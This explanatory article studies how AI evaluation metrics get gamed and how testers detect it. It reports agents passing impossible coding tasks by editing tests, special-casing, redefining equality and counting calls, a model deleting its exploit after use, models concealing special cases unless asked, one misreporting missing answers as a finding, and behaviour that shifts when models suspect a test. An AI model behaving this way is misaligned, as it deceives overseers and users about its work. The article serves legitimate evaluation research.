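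The setting matters as much as the definition. Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of Gray Swan's runs, but its rate on OWE-Bench was at most 5.3 per cent, as was every other model's. Its rate therefore differed by a factor of nearly ten or more between two tests in the same season. OpenAI's rate fell by a similar factor, from between 11 and 14 per cent on AISI's hacking tasks to about 1 per cent on Gray Swan's ordinary ones, so the change of test could explain the whole fall. Low rates aren't new either. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models in May on tasks with natural shortcuts, and the lowest rate was already 0 per cent.

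Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers are unlikely to have trained on them directly, but they may have trained on similar situations. When Anthropic trained a model on situations similar to its blackmail test, the model's score improved much more than its behaviour did elsewhere. The newest models probably do cheat less on ordinary tasks like those in Gray Swan's test, but the results don't show how often they cheat on other work.

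### What each kind of audit misses

Attacking a benchmark before release can reveal possible exploits, while a record of what happened can show whether models used them. For example, BenchJack found a way to pass nearly every task in SWE-bench Verified without solving any. But the best published score was about 81 per cent when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that benchmark in February 2026, so the leading models were evidently not using such an effective exploit at the time. OpenAI dropped the benchmark because of faulty tests and leaked solutions, and BenchJack's main exploit didn't depend on either.

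An attack can find only the flaws that the attacker looks for and can exploit, and it doesn't show how often models will use them. But it also protects against future models, whereas a clean set of records applies only to the models, instructions and tools that produced it.

Records don't reveal every exploit. A model that remembers a leaked solution may type it in, and the record will look like skilled work. Wang and colleagues also mention a case documented by Anthropic in which a model deleted its exploit after using it. A reviewer who saw only the final files would have missed this, though a full log of commands would show the deletion.

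Finding no cheating is weaker evidence when reviewers miss some cases. If a reviewer who catches every case finds none in 100 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the reviewer catches only 61 per cent of cases, as Ren and colleagues' judge did, the true rate could be nearly 5 per cent.

Wang and colleagues argue for auditing first, because reading the records of each run costs money and reveals a flaw only after an agent has exploited it. Auditing first also makes sense because one repair can remove a whole category of cheating. In Kouremetis's study, for example, removing web access would have prevented the online searches, so nobody would have had to detect them.

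OWE-Bench is a good test of how much gaming remains after such precautions, because its designers also audited the records of the runs. They counted an attempt whenever an agent's commands showed it pursuing the score without doing the intended engineering work, even if the attempt failed. Language models read all 2,912 runs, and people checked every case counted as an attempt. The designers found attempts in 38 runs.

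No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score, because the grader used its own clean files. Attempts to recover hidden answers also failed. But eight attempts earned some credit by exploiting gaps in the tasks themselves. For instance, some programs meant to reconstruct mechanical parts returned stored copies of the public examples. Trial attacks and isolation had not closed these gaps, and the designers found them only by reading the records. They set the eight scores to zero, which lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points.

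## Changing outputs and tasks in known ways

Reading the records of every run is slow, and reviewers can still disagree about what counts as cheating. A tester can avoid much of this work and disagreement by making a change whose correct effect is known in advance. Rewording an answer should not change its score, making a product worse should lower its score, and nobody should be able to pass an impossible task. Any other result indicates a fault, which the tester can detect without measuring the goal itself.

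### Rewording an answer

RewardBench, a popular test for reward models, pairs a better answer with a worse one and checks which the model scores higher. Leading models are right at least 95 per cent of the time. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench's items in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, then retested ten top models. Some changes follow a template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate typing errors or paraphrase the text, and some apply only to code, mathematics or safety questions.

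They looked at rankings because a reward model might justifiably take a few points off for stray quotation marks. If the same quotation marks are added to both answers, their order should stay the same.

Accuracy fell substantially across models and types of change, sometimes to below chance. The mathematics items in RewardBench show why. Every better solution puts its final answer in a box, and every worse one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two layouts, one model's accuracy fell from above 95 per cent to 73. Its accuracy would have stayed the same if it had used only the mathematics, and would have fallen from 100 per cent to zero if it had used only the layout, so at least a fifth of its verdicts depended on the layout.

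The ranking of the reward models changed too. Among the seven that score each answer directly, the model that was most accurate on the original items lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. Someone choosing a reward model by the original ranking could therefore easily pick the wrong one, whereas new pictures had hardly changed the ranking of ImageNet models.

A fall in accuracy can also understate how many verdicts a change affects. If the change turns 10 per cent of verdicts from right to wrong and 5 per cent from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 5 points although 15 per cent of verdicts are different. Counting changed verdicts avoids this, and doesn't require anyone to know which answer is better.

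Wu and colleagues also tried to fix this by training a reward model with an extra penalty, equal to a constant times the squared difference between its scores for an answer and for a paraphrase of it. The table gives the share of correct rankings with and without the penalty.

| Type of prompt | Ordinary, original items | Ordinary, altered items | With penalty, original items | With penalty, altered items |
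|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty lowered accuracy on all four sets of original items and raised it on three of the four altered sets. A developer who looked only at RewardBench would have rejected the new model. But when each model chose the best of 64 answers, a language-model judge preferred the new model's choices, in up to 59 per cent of comparisons.

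Tests like these can detect when a metric reacts to something it should ignore, but they miss errors that affect the original and changed answers in the same way. A scorer that gives every answer the same score passes, and one that overrates long answers will probably overrate a long paraphrase too. The changes also must not affect the score an answer deserves, which is hard to guarantee when a language model writes the paraphrases or a program deletes a random word.

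Training on the altered items would spoil the test, because a good result would then show only that the model had learned to ignore those particular changes. Wu and colleagues trained only on paraphrases, so their other changes remained a fair test. On those changes, the accuracy loss on chat prompts fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points. But *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses reWordBench to compare training methods, which makes the benchmark a target. Testers should therefore keep some items and some kinds of change private.

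### Scoring equivalent content as a class

Designers can also build invariance into the metric. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) considers a regulator that audits what an online platform recommends to children. A detector gives each item a harm score between 0 and 1, and the platform passes if the average score of its recommendations is below a limit. The platform can often choose between versions of the same content that differ in caption, thumbnail or wording.

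They prove that scoring each version separately lets the platform manipulate the result. If two equivalent versions of a harmful post score 0.95 and 0.15, a platform that shows only the one scoring 0.15 lowers its average score without protecting anyone. The proof requires only one pair of equivalent versions with different scores.

Their repair sorts equivalent versions into published classes and gives every version the highest score in its class. Both versions of the post then score 0.95, so switching between them doesn't raise the score. If the auditor wants one score per class and never wants to lower a version's score, the class score must be at least as high as the highest score in it, so no other rule can raise scores by less.

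The repair also yields a guarantee. Let α be the lowest class score among the harmful classes. Every harmful recommendation then adds at least α to the total, so

share of harmful recommendations ≤ average class score / α.

Burnat and Davidson's worked example has four harmless items and three harmful posts with two versions each, and α is 0.85. A limit of 0.20 allows at most 0.20/0.85, or 24 per cent, of recommendations to be harmful. The table gives the harmful share when the platform picks whatever is most profitable within the limit.

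| Limit on average score | Versions scored separately | Classes scored |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 1.2% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 7.4% |

All their tests are synthetic. They also generated 500 random catalogues, in which the average harmful share was 100 per cent with separate scoring and 11.6 per cent with class scoring. But they gave every harmful post one version that the detector caught and a slightly more profitable one that it mostly missed, so a large gap was almost certain. Another example borrows its classes from HateCheck, a public set of test sentences for hate-speech detectors, but its scores are invented too. The proofs hold for any scores, but nobody has yet measured how much a real platform could gain by switching versions, or how high α would be in a real audit.

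Class scoring removes errors that differ between versions of the same content, but not errors that all versions share. If the detector gives every version of some harmful post a score of 0.05 or less, α is at most 0.05. A limit of 0.20 then caps the harmful share of recommendations at 400 per cent or more, which guarantees nothing. Burnat and Davidson advise reporting such classes separately as uncertified.

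If the auditor mistakenly puts one harmful item in a harmless class, the platform can recommend that item and nothing else. The rule can also penalise harmless content, because one false alarm raises the score of the whole class. The worked example can't show this problem because each of its harmless classes has only one version.

A platform that optimises against the published classes would look for new versions that the classes don't cover, so an auditor would have to keep updating them. Burnat and Davidson leave this search out of their model.

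### Making a product worse on purpose

A metric can also improve when outputs get worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012), by Kohavi and colleagues, describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent. Bing judged its progress mainly by its share of searches and its revenue, so the bug registered as an improvement.

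When ordinary search results are bad, people search again and click on more advertisements. Queries per user are the number of visits multiplied by the number of queries per visit, and a worse product can raise queries per visit before it lowers the number of visits. Suppose someone makes 10 visits a month with 2 queries each. If bad results raise the queries per visit to 2.3 and cut the visits to 9.6, the total rises from 20 queries to about 22, although the user is less satisfied and has started to leave.

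A company can run this test deliberately by giving a small random group of users a version known to be worse, such as one that hides the best result in some searches. Both groups use the product in the same weeks, so drift can't explain a difference between them. If a metric improves in the group with the worse version, it isn't safe to use as the only target. According to the textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation*, Bing weighs revenue against measures of user experience, including sessions per user.

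If the metric doesn't move when the service is deliberately made worse, it may be insensitive or the experiment may be too small. If it falls, it has passed only for that kind of damage. Revenue, for example, could fall when pages load slowly but rise when the results get worse. A two-week experiment will miss users who give up after two months. Unlike rewording, this test also gives real people a worse service.

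A developer can do the same thing with AI outputs, without involving users, by damaging good answers and rescoring them. The damage should change the score more than harmless rewording does. The medical rubrics failed this test, because deleting an answer's key recommendation changed the reward less than paraphrasing the answer did. If developers train a scorer on the same kinds of damage, it may learn to recognise the deletions without getting better at judging medical advice.

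Checks of this kind differ from detectors that already know the true objective. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, report that their method for reinforcement learning found 81.7 per cent of the gaming that experts had identified, and that 78.4 per cent of its alarms were correct. The same figures appear in an earlier version of the work, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, where two of the six detectors compare the training reward with the true reward. A developer would have to measure the true objective to use those two. Because the figures match, they are weak evidence that stress tests can catch gaming without measuring the true objective.

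### Tasks that nobody can do honestly

The third change is to the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests for programming tasks so that no program that follows the written specification can pass. The "one-off" version changes the expected result of one test, for example to 5 when the specification implies that *f*(2) is 4. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it. Any pass therefore shows that the agent met the tests without doing the task as specified.

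The researchers built 103 tasks of each version from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and 349 of each from SWE-bench Verified. A language model wrote the changes. The researchers dropped any SWE-bench task where the original correct fix or an empty submission passed the new tests. Agents could read and edit the test files and submit up to ten times. Their instructions told them to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification.

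GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 per cent of the one-off LiveCodeBench puzzles. The agents used four methods:

- editing the tests
- special-casing, which means writing code that recognises the test and returns what it expects
- redefining "equals" so that a comparison always succeeds
- counting calls, so that the same question can get two different answers

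On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods. Making the test files read-only therefore helped most with models like Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests cut passes on the conflicting tasks to nearly zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks.

Newer models still do this. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran three Claude models on the LiveCodeBench puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7 per cent of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8 per cent and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7 per cent. Every pass came from writing a special case into the code for a one-off task, and Sonnet passed 43 per cent of the one-off tasks. These results don't show that Sonnet 5.5 is worse than GPT-5, because Ghosh gave the agents different tools and instructions.

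Instructions make a big difference. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on another set of impossible coding problems, with and without a prompt discouraging hacking. The table shows these alongside results from the other two studies.

| What changed | Model | Passes before | Passes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose instructions replaced by the strictest (Zhong and colleagues, puzzles) | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
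| Somewhat looser instructions replaced by strict ones (Zhong and colleagues, SWE-bench) | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and call for a person (Zhong and colleagues, SWE-bench) | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| "This session is recorded." added (Ghosh) | Sonnet 5.5 | 37% | 10% |
| Rule against special-casing added (Ghosh) | Sonnet 5.5 | 37% | 2% |
| Prompt against hacking added (Anthropic) | Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
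| Prompt against hacking added (Anthropic) | Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |

A pass rate therefore describes a model with a particular prompt and set of tools, and it doesn't always measure disobedience. The loosest prompt in *ImpossibleBench* included instructions to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, so any agent had to break one of them. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) addresses this conflict in one variant of a set of 20 small impossible tasks by adding a sentence that gives the specification priority. Without such a sentence, a pass is still metric gaming in the sense used here, but the agent may be making an honest guess about what the user wants.

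The tasks also need testing. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) left out 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks because the changed test files were broken, and some didn't compile. The original quality check could not catch this because a broken file fails both the correct fix and the empty submission. An agent can't pass such a task by special-casing, so broken tasks may hide gaming. If GPT-5 passed none of the broken conflicting tasks, its pass rate would rise from 54 per cent to about 67 per cent when only the working ones are counted. A simple extra check would be to write a cheating solution for each task and make sure that it passes.

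Impossible tasks are also good for testing the judges that read agents' records, because every pass is known to be gaming. As judges, two Claude models caught 86 to 89 per cent of the passes on the puzzles but only 42 to 65 per cent on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case, the agent justified the wrong behaviour as "backward compatibility" and the judge accepted this. In Ghosh's study, a newer judge caught all 55 passes, though these were plain special cases. Every final report that Ghosh requested from the models disclosed the special case, but Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it unprompted in any of their 52 passes.

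Impossible tasks can't show how often a model games a task that it could do honestly. Agents sometimes cheat before an honest attempt has failed. In Ghosh's study, 16 of the 55 special cases were in the agent's first version, before it had run any test. For solvable tasks, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compares the pass rate on tests that the agent can see with the rate on hidden tests that combine the same features. Leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and smaller models had larger gaps. These tasks are closer to ordinary work, but the gap is harder to interpret because an honest programmer can also write features that work separately but fail when combined.

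Results from an impossible task can also mislead if the model recognises it as a test. Telling a model that it is being tested should not change its behaviour, so comparing runs with and without that information is another invariance test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into a shortcut and added one line describing it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs without the line and 53 per cent with it. For Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. This was a quick experiment on one task, but a low rate from a model like Fable 5.2 could mean either that it rarely games metrics or that it noticed the test.

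A model may suspect it is being tested without saying so. Only one of Ghosh's 570 ordinary transcripts contained a remark that the task looked like a test, but the transcripts left out the models' private reasoning. Anthropic also looks for such suspicion inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company reported awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but said little about how the behaviour changed.

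Training on impossible tasks would do similar damage. A model could learn to look for contradictory tests and stop when it finds one. Its pass rate would then fall close to zero, but it could still special-case tests that don't contradict anything. Anthropic's blackmail test had the same weakness.

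## Counter-metrics and how to read a disagreement

Stress tests show how a metric could fail. To notice when one is failing in use, a team can track a counter-metric, which is a second measure that is kept out of the optimisation and should get worse or stay flat if somebody is gaming the first. Fuel use on the road served as a counter-metric for European cars, as the national test did for schools in Texas.

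### Choosing the second measure

A team can choose a counter-metric by identifying the easiest way to raise the first measure without improving the goal, then measuring whatever that would damage. For example, in *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words but ignored whether the answers were right.

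The easiest way to raise this reward is to write more. But the model could produce at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words) per response, and it was instructed to put "yes" or "no" at the end, so extra text could push the answer past the limit. After training, the average response to 320 test questions had grown from 107 to 193 words. The share with a properly formatted answer had fallen from 90 to 11 per cent, and accuracy had fallen from 50 to 7 per cent.

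The share of responses that contain an answer would have been an excellent counter-metric here. A program can count it without knowing any law. It doesn't measure legal reasoning, and it doesn't need to, because its only job is to react to one shortcut. The same method gives counter-metrics for other cases:

| First measure | Cheapest way to improve it | Counter-metric |
|---|---|---|
| Points on a medical checklist | Mention more items | Factual errors per answer |
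| Searches per user | Show worse results | Visits per user |
| Software tests the agent can see | Write special cases for them | Hidden tests with other inputs |
| Laboratory fuel consumption | Prepare the car for the test | Fuel bought per kilometre driven |

A narrow counter-metric covers only the shortcut that somebody thought of. A team also needs at least one broader check on the goal itself, which usually costs more or takes longer.

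### Guardrails, delays, secret tests and experts

Companies that run online experiments use guardrail measures, which don't have to improve but must not fall by more than a set amount. A common mistake is to approve a change because the guardrail shows no statistically significant fall. Small experiments rarely find a significant fall, even when there is a real one. Suppose a company will tolerate a 1 per cent fall, and the measured change is zero with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. The true fall could be three times the limit. It is safer to approve the change only if even the largest fall within the margin of error is smaller than the limit, which requires a larger experiment.

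Guardrails also produce false alarms. If a company checks ten independent guardrails and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, at least one will go off in about 40 per cent of harmless experiments.

Delayed outcomes, such as whether customers are still subscribed two months later, are harder to game because they arrive after the optimisation has finished. But they take time to measure, so companies try to predict them from early data. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) cites a study of 200 Netflix experiments by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, in which predictions from the first 14 days were consistent with 63-day outcomes 95 per cent of the time. But their precision for launch decisions was 79 per cent, so about a fifth of the launches based on them would have looked wrong after 63 days.

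A secret test set contains new questions of the same kind as the public ones, so it can reveal leaked answers and excessive tuning to particular questions. If the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing, the secret set won't reveal that, because it uses the same rule.

Secret questions may also be harder, as the new ImageNet pictures probably were, so it is useful to compare a model's drop in score with other models' drops. If most models lose 3 points on the secret set and one loses 9, the extra 6 points need another explanation. This comparison still requires many questions, because with 500 in each set and accuracy around 70 per cent, the difference between one model's two scores has a standard error of 2.9 points.

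Expert review is the broadest check, because a person can notice faults that nobody listed in advance. For the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects, human evaluators compare each piece of AI work with a paid professional's version. The score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8 per cent.

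Expert review is expensive, so most teams can review only a sample of outputs. A random sample of fifty will almost certainly include a fault that affects one output in ten, but has only a 39 per cent chance of including one that affects one in a hundred. Reviewers should therefore also look at a separate batch of the highest-scoring outputs, where faults that raise the score are most likely to appear. Reviewers shouldn't know the scores when they judge the outputs.

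### Why the errors must be independent

A counter-metric that makes the same errors as the first metric will confirm them. In the normal selection model, the best of 100 candidates scores 3.55, of which 1.77 is true quality and the rest is error. Suppose a second, equally accurate metric scores the same candidate. If the two metrics' errors are unrelated, the second score averages 1.77, and the gap between the two scores shows all of the inflation. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the second score averages 3.11, and the gap of 0.44 shows only a quarter of the inflation.

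Two metrics can agree because both are accurate or because they share errors, so a high correlation between their scores doesn't show that either is accurate. To distinguish the two cases, a team needs true ratings for some outputs. With scores and ratings on a common scale, it can subtract the ratings from each metric's scores and check whether the two metrics' errors are correlated.

Language-model judges, for example, probably share errors. Pombal and colleagues showed that choosing translations by one metric inflates related metrics. They also tested two language-model judges, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore. When they chose Chinese-to-English translations by either judge, both judges' scores rose, while scores from COMET and the simpler chrF fell. This comparison had no human ratings, so the judges could in principle have been right that the translations were better.

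One of Sahoo and Shenk's own diagnostics failed in a similar way. Their "Confidence Theater Score" was supposed to detect answers that only looked lawyerly, but it depended almost entirely on length, which was also part of the reward. Although nobody had optimised for the score directly, nearly every response scored close to the maximum after training, so the score could no longer distinguish between responses.

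### How large a gap is suspicious

Even without gaming, a headline metric and its counter-metric rarely move by the same amount, so a team first needs to know how they relate when nobody is optimising for either. Suppose a team has 20 versions of a model that it never tuned on the headline score, and 1 extra point on the counter-metric goes with 0.5 extra points on the headline score on average. Individual versions scatter around this trend with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, called the residual spread.

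The team then tunes a version on the headline score. It gains 3 points on that score and 1 on the counter-metric.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Headline gain that the counter-metric predicts | 1 × 0.5 | 0.5 points |
| Unexplained gain | 3 − 0.5 | 2.5 points |
| Unexplained gain in residual spreads | 2.5 / 0.4 | about 6 |

Ordinary scatter almost never produces a gap of six spreads, so the tuning has probably changed the relation between the two measures. Some of the 2.5 points could still be real improvement that the counter-metric doesn't register.

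A smaller gap needs more care, because the threshold depends on how the team picked the version. If the team made 41 versions that were really all the same and kept the one with the highest headline score, that version would typically be 2.2 spreads above the line by luck. With only six untuned versions, the line and the spread are rough estimates, so a gap would have to reach at least 2.8 spreads to be as convincing as 2 spreads normally are. The untuned versions should also differ by several points, since a line fitted to tiny differences may not hold for a gain of 3 points.

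### Correcting a metric with several others

MINTADJUST, the correction that Pombal and colleagues propose for inflated translation metrics, extends this calculation to several counter-metrics. In their main test, the inflated metric was COMET, which a system called Tower-v2 had used to choose its translations. The correction works in three steps:

1. Take translations from a system that did not use COMET, and score each with COMET and four other metrics.
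2. Train a statistical model to predict the COMET score from the other four.
3. Score the suspect system's translations with those four metrics, and use the predicted COMET score in place of the real one.

Step 2 needs no human ratings. Pombal and colleagues used such ratings only afterwards, to check the result in 11 language pairs. They calculated how confidently people preferred one system to another, did the same for each metric, and scored the agreement between the two from 0 to 1.

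| Method | All comparisons | Strongest rival systems only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX instead of COMET | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

The correction made no practical difference overall and only a small one against the strongest systems, where there were just 32 comparisons. Replacing COMET with any of the other three neural metrics was slightly worse than keeping it, and replacing it with chrF was much worse.

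The correction probably helped so little because of shared errors again. Three of the four other metrics are neural networks with similar training, so choosing by COMET inflated them too, though by less. Pombal and colleagues hoped combining them would dilute these biases. But leaving out the neural metrics was much worse. With only BLEU and chrF as inputs, agreement fell to 0.61, because those two metrics measure translation quality poorly. A counter-metric has to be both accurate and independent, and it is hard to find one like that for translation.

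Other versions did better. The best of 18 combinations used only metrics that compare a translation with a human one, trained on all the other systems in the competition, and raised agreement to 0.866. All 18 were compared on the same test data, so this figure probably overstates what the method would achieve elsewhere. More usefully, the correction worked about as well when Pombal and colleagues trained it on other developers' systems, so an evaluator can use it without an untuned copy of the suspect system.

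### Monitors during training

A developer can also watch two measures while training is under way. Sahoo and Shenk recorded both the reward and the correctness of each answer, and used them to calculate two monitors. One is a rolling correlation between the reward and correctness over the latest 128 scores. The other, the regret gap, resembles the calculation in the invented example:

regret gap = gain in reward − α × gain in correctness.

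Here α is the slope relating reward to correctness during the first tenth of training. By the end of training, the rolling correlation was −0.020 and the regret gap was 1.097. The model had gained about 1.1 units of reward with no matching gain in correctness.

Both monitors gave the right indication, but each has a weakness. The correlation was close to zero throughout, which showed that the reward had never tracked correctness. A developer could have learned this before training. The correlation can also miss gradual reward inflation. If every answer's reward rises by the same amount each week while quality doesn't change, the better answers in each batch still score higher and the correlation stays the same.

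The regret gap would detect that inflation, but it depends on a starting period without gaming. In this experiment, accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent between steps 15 and 45 of 476, within the period used to set α. If the reward rises while correctness falls in that period, α can be negative, and the formula then treats further gaming as normal.

The measure of correctness was also poorly suited to detecting this failure. It gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, so a model that guesses and a model that never answers both average about 0. On the 320 test questions, it would have fallen only from 0.10 to 0.035 while accuracy collapsed.

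### Proxies that mislead within groups

An average can also hide a disagreement. Suppose a video service changes its recommendations and watch time rises for everyone. New users, who make up 80 per cent of the audience, enjoy the service more and keep using it for longer. Heavy users watch more for a while, then get tired of it and leave. Watch time is then a good proxy for most users but misleading for heavy users, and the overall figures don't show the problem.

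Amudala's PROXIMA program searches past experiments for such groups. A group counts as fragile in an experiment if the proxy's effect in that group has the opposite sign to the long-term effect across all users. Amudala tested the program on simulated experiments made from two public datasets. In 50 experiments made from an advertising trial with 14 million records, 13 per cent of groups were fragile under the best proxy. In 30 experiments made from a short-video service's data on about 7,200 users, 68 per cent were fragile.

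Even so, decisions based on these proxies matched decisions based on the long-term outcome in 98.4 per cent of cases on average. That figure is little evidence of the proxies' quality, because a rule to launch everything would have scored the same. Using the proxies meant launching all 80 changes, and using the long-term outcome meant launching all but one. Picking the proxy by correlation alone also led to the same choices as using PROXIMA's combined score.

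The 68 per cent is also hard to interpret. It is above the 50 per cent that pure noise would produce, so the groups probably differ. But PROXIMA compares each group's proxy with the outcome for all users instead of that group's own outcome. If a change harms heavy users and their proxy correctly falls, PROXIMA counts the proxy as wrong. To find where a proxy misleads, a team should compare each group's proxy with that group's own long-term outcome, and correct for the number of groups it checks.

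### A tie on benchmarks and a gap at work

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were nearly tied at the top. But when people at Epoch graded the models by hand on tasks from their own work, Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 82, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

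The models' predecessors, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had been close on both measures. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored each at 65 per cent in *We tried to automate Epoch*. If the tasks in the two rounds were comparable, Anthropic's new model had improved a great deal at this work and OpenAI's had not.

Hand grading can catch failures that an automatic scorer might reward. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with too small a token budget, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. That report would have earned credit on a checklist item such as "reports a key finding".

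A tie on an index can hide real differences in what models are good at. Lee reports, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but 164 in software against Fable's 167. If Epoch's work needs judgement more than mathematics, two models can tie on the index and differ at work without any gaming. Gaming is still possible, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks OpenAI's model is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly.

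There were also few tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report 11 for the October round. If the November round was about the same size, and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the 17-point gap would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. The true gap could then be only a few points. Each round also covered only six models, too few to establish how much hand-graded scores normally differ from the index.

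Epoch's measure also changes over time. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably most of the time. Removing such tasks keeps the test difficult, but a model's average can then stay the same from one round to the next even as the model improves.

### When the counter-metric becomes a target

The main objection to counter-metrics is that they stop working once they affect decisions. If a team rejects every version that fails the counter-metric, developers will keep making versions until one passes, so they will be selecting on both measures.

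The normal selection model shows what the team gains and loses. Suppose it has two equally accurate metrics with independent errors, and 100 candidates:

| How the team picks the winner | First metric | Second metric | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the first metric only | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| By the average of both | 3.07 | 3.07 | 2.05 |

Using both metrics leads to a better choice, but the two then agree on a figure that is too high, so comparing them no longer reveals the error. The objection is therefore right that a measure loses its value as a check when it helps to make the decision. It can still be worth using that way, because the decision improves.

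A counter-metric becomes unreliable faster under more optimisation pressure. Consulting one for three candidate releases puts it under only about 0.4 nats of pressure, far less than a training reward is under. The risk grows if the team lets developers resubmit without limit, because a gamed version can eventually pass by luck.

Teams have four main ways to protect a counter-metric, and each has a cost:

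| Protection | How it helps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Developers can't tune to a measure that will soon change | Breaks the trend, and each new measure needs its own baseline |
| Secrecy | Developers can't aim at what they don't know | Outsiders can't find its mistakes, and every pass or fail reveals a little |
| Random audits | Any output might face expert review | Takes experts' time and misses rare faults |
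| Watching without gating | Nobody gains by raising the measure | A warning may lead to nothing |

Rotation works poorly if the team draws from a short, known list, because developers can tune to the whole list. Keeping the questions secret doesn't help if the scoring method has a general weakness, as AlpacaEval's judge did.

Random audits deter people only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a team audits 10 per cent of submissions and its reviewers catch 61 per cent of the gaming they look at. People who game the metric are then caught about 6 per cent of the time, so the penalty has to be at least 15 times the gain for gaming to leave them worse off on average. Few organisations punish a misleading benchmark score that heavily.

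A counter-metric stays most reliable when a team monitors it without using it to approve or reject versions, but the team may then override its warnings, as OpenAI did with its expert testers' doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o. A reasonable compromise is to agree in advance to investigate any gap between the metric and the counter-metric above a certain size. Developers then have less reason to tune to the counter-metric, because it can't reject a version by itself, but nobody can ignore the warning either. The team can use a separate, cheaper set of guardrails to approve or reject versions and accept that those will become less reliable over time.

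### What to do when two measures disagree

A disagreement shows that at least one of the measures has missed something, but not which one. The cheapest checks should come first:

1. Measure both again with fresh runs, since the gap may be luck, especially if the team picked the version for its high score.
2. Look for changes in the measures themselves, such as new graders, different tasks or a software update. Then score some known good and known bad outputs with both.
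3. Read the outputs where the two measures differ most, and check whether they come from one group of users or one kind of task.
4. Ask experts to judge a sample of those outputs without seeing either score.

The third step often resolves the disagreement, because the cause tends to be visible. A reader would have needed only a few responses from Sahoo and Shenk's model to notice that they stopped before the answer.

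A counter-metric's alarms are false more often than people may expect. Suppose 20 per cent of tuned versions are gamed, and the counter-metric flags 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. Out of 100 versions, it will flag 16 correctly and 8 wrongly, so a third of its alarms are false. If only 5 per cent of versions are gamed, 70 per cent of its alarms are false.

Some counter-metrics are wrong in a predictable direction. BLEU, for example, tends to fall when a system's wording becomes freer, even if quality improves. Others accurately measure something narrower than the goal. Epoch's hand grading put Fable 5.2 well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, though it called Astra bad at software engineering. Both rankings could be correct for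 their own tasks. A law firm and a research group might reasonably choose different models, and each would learn most by grading a few dozen of its own tasks.

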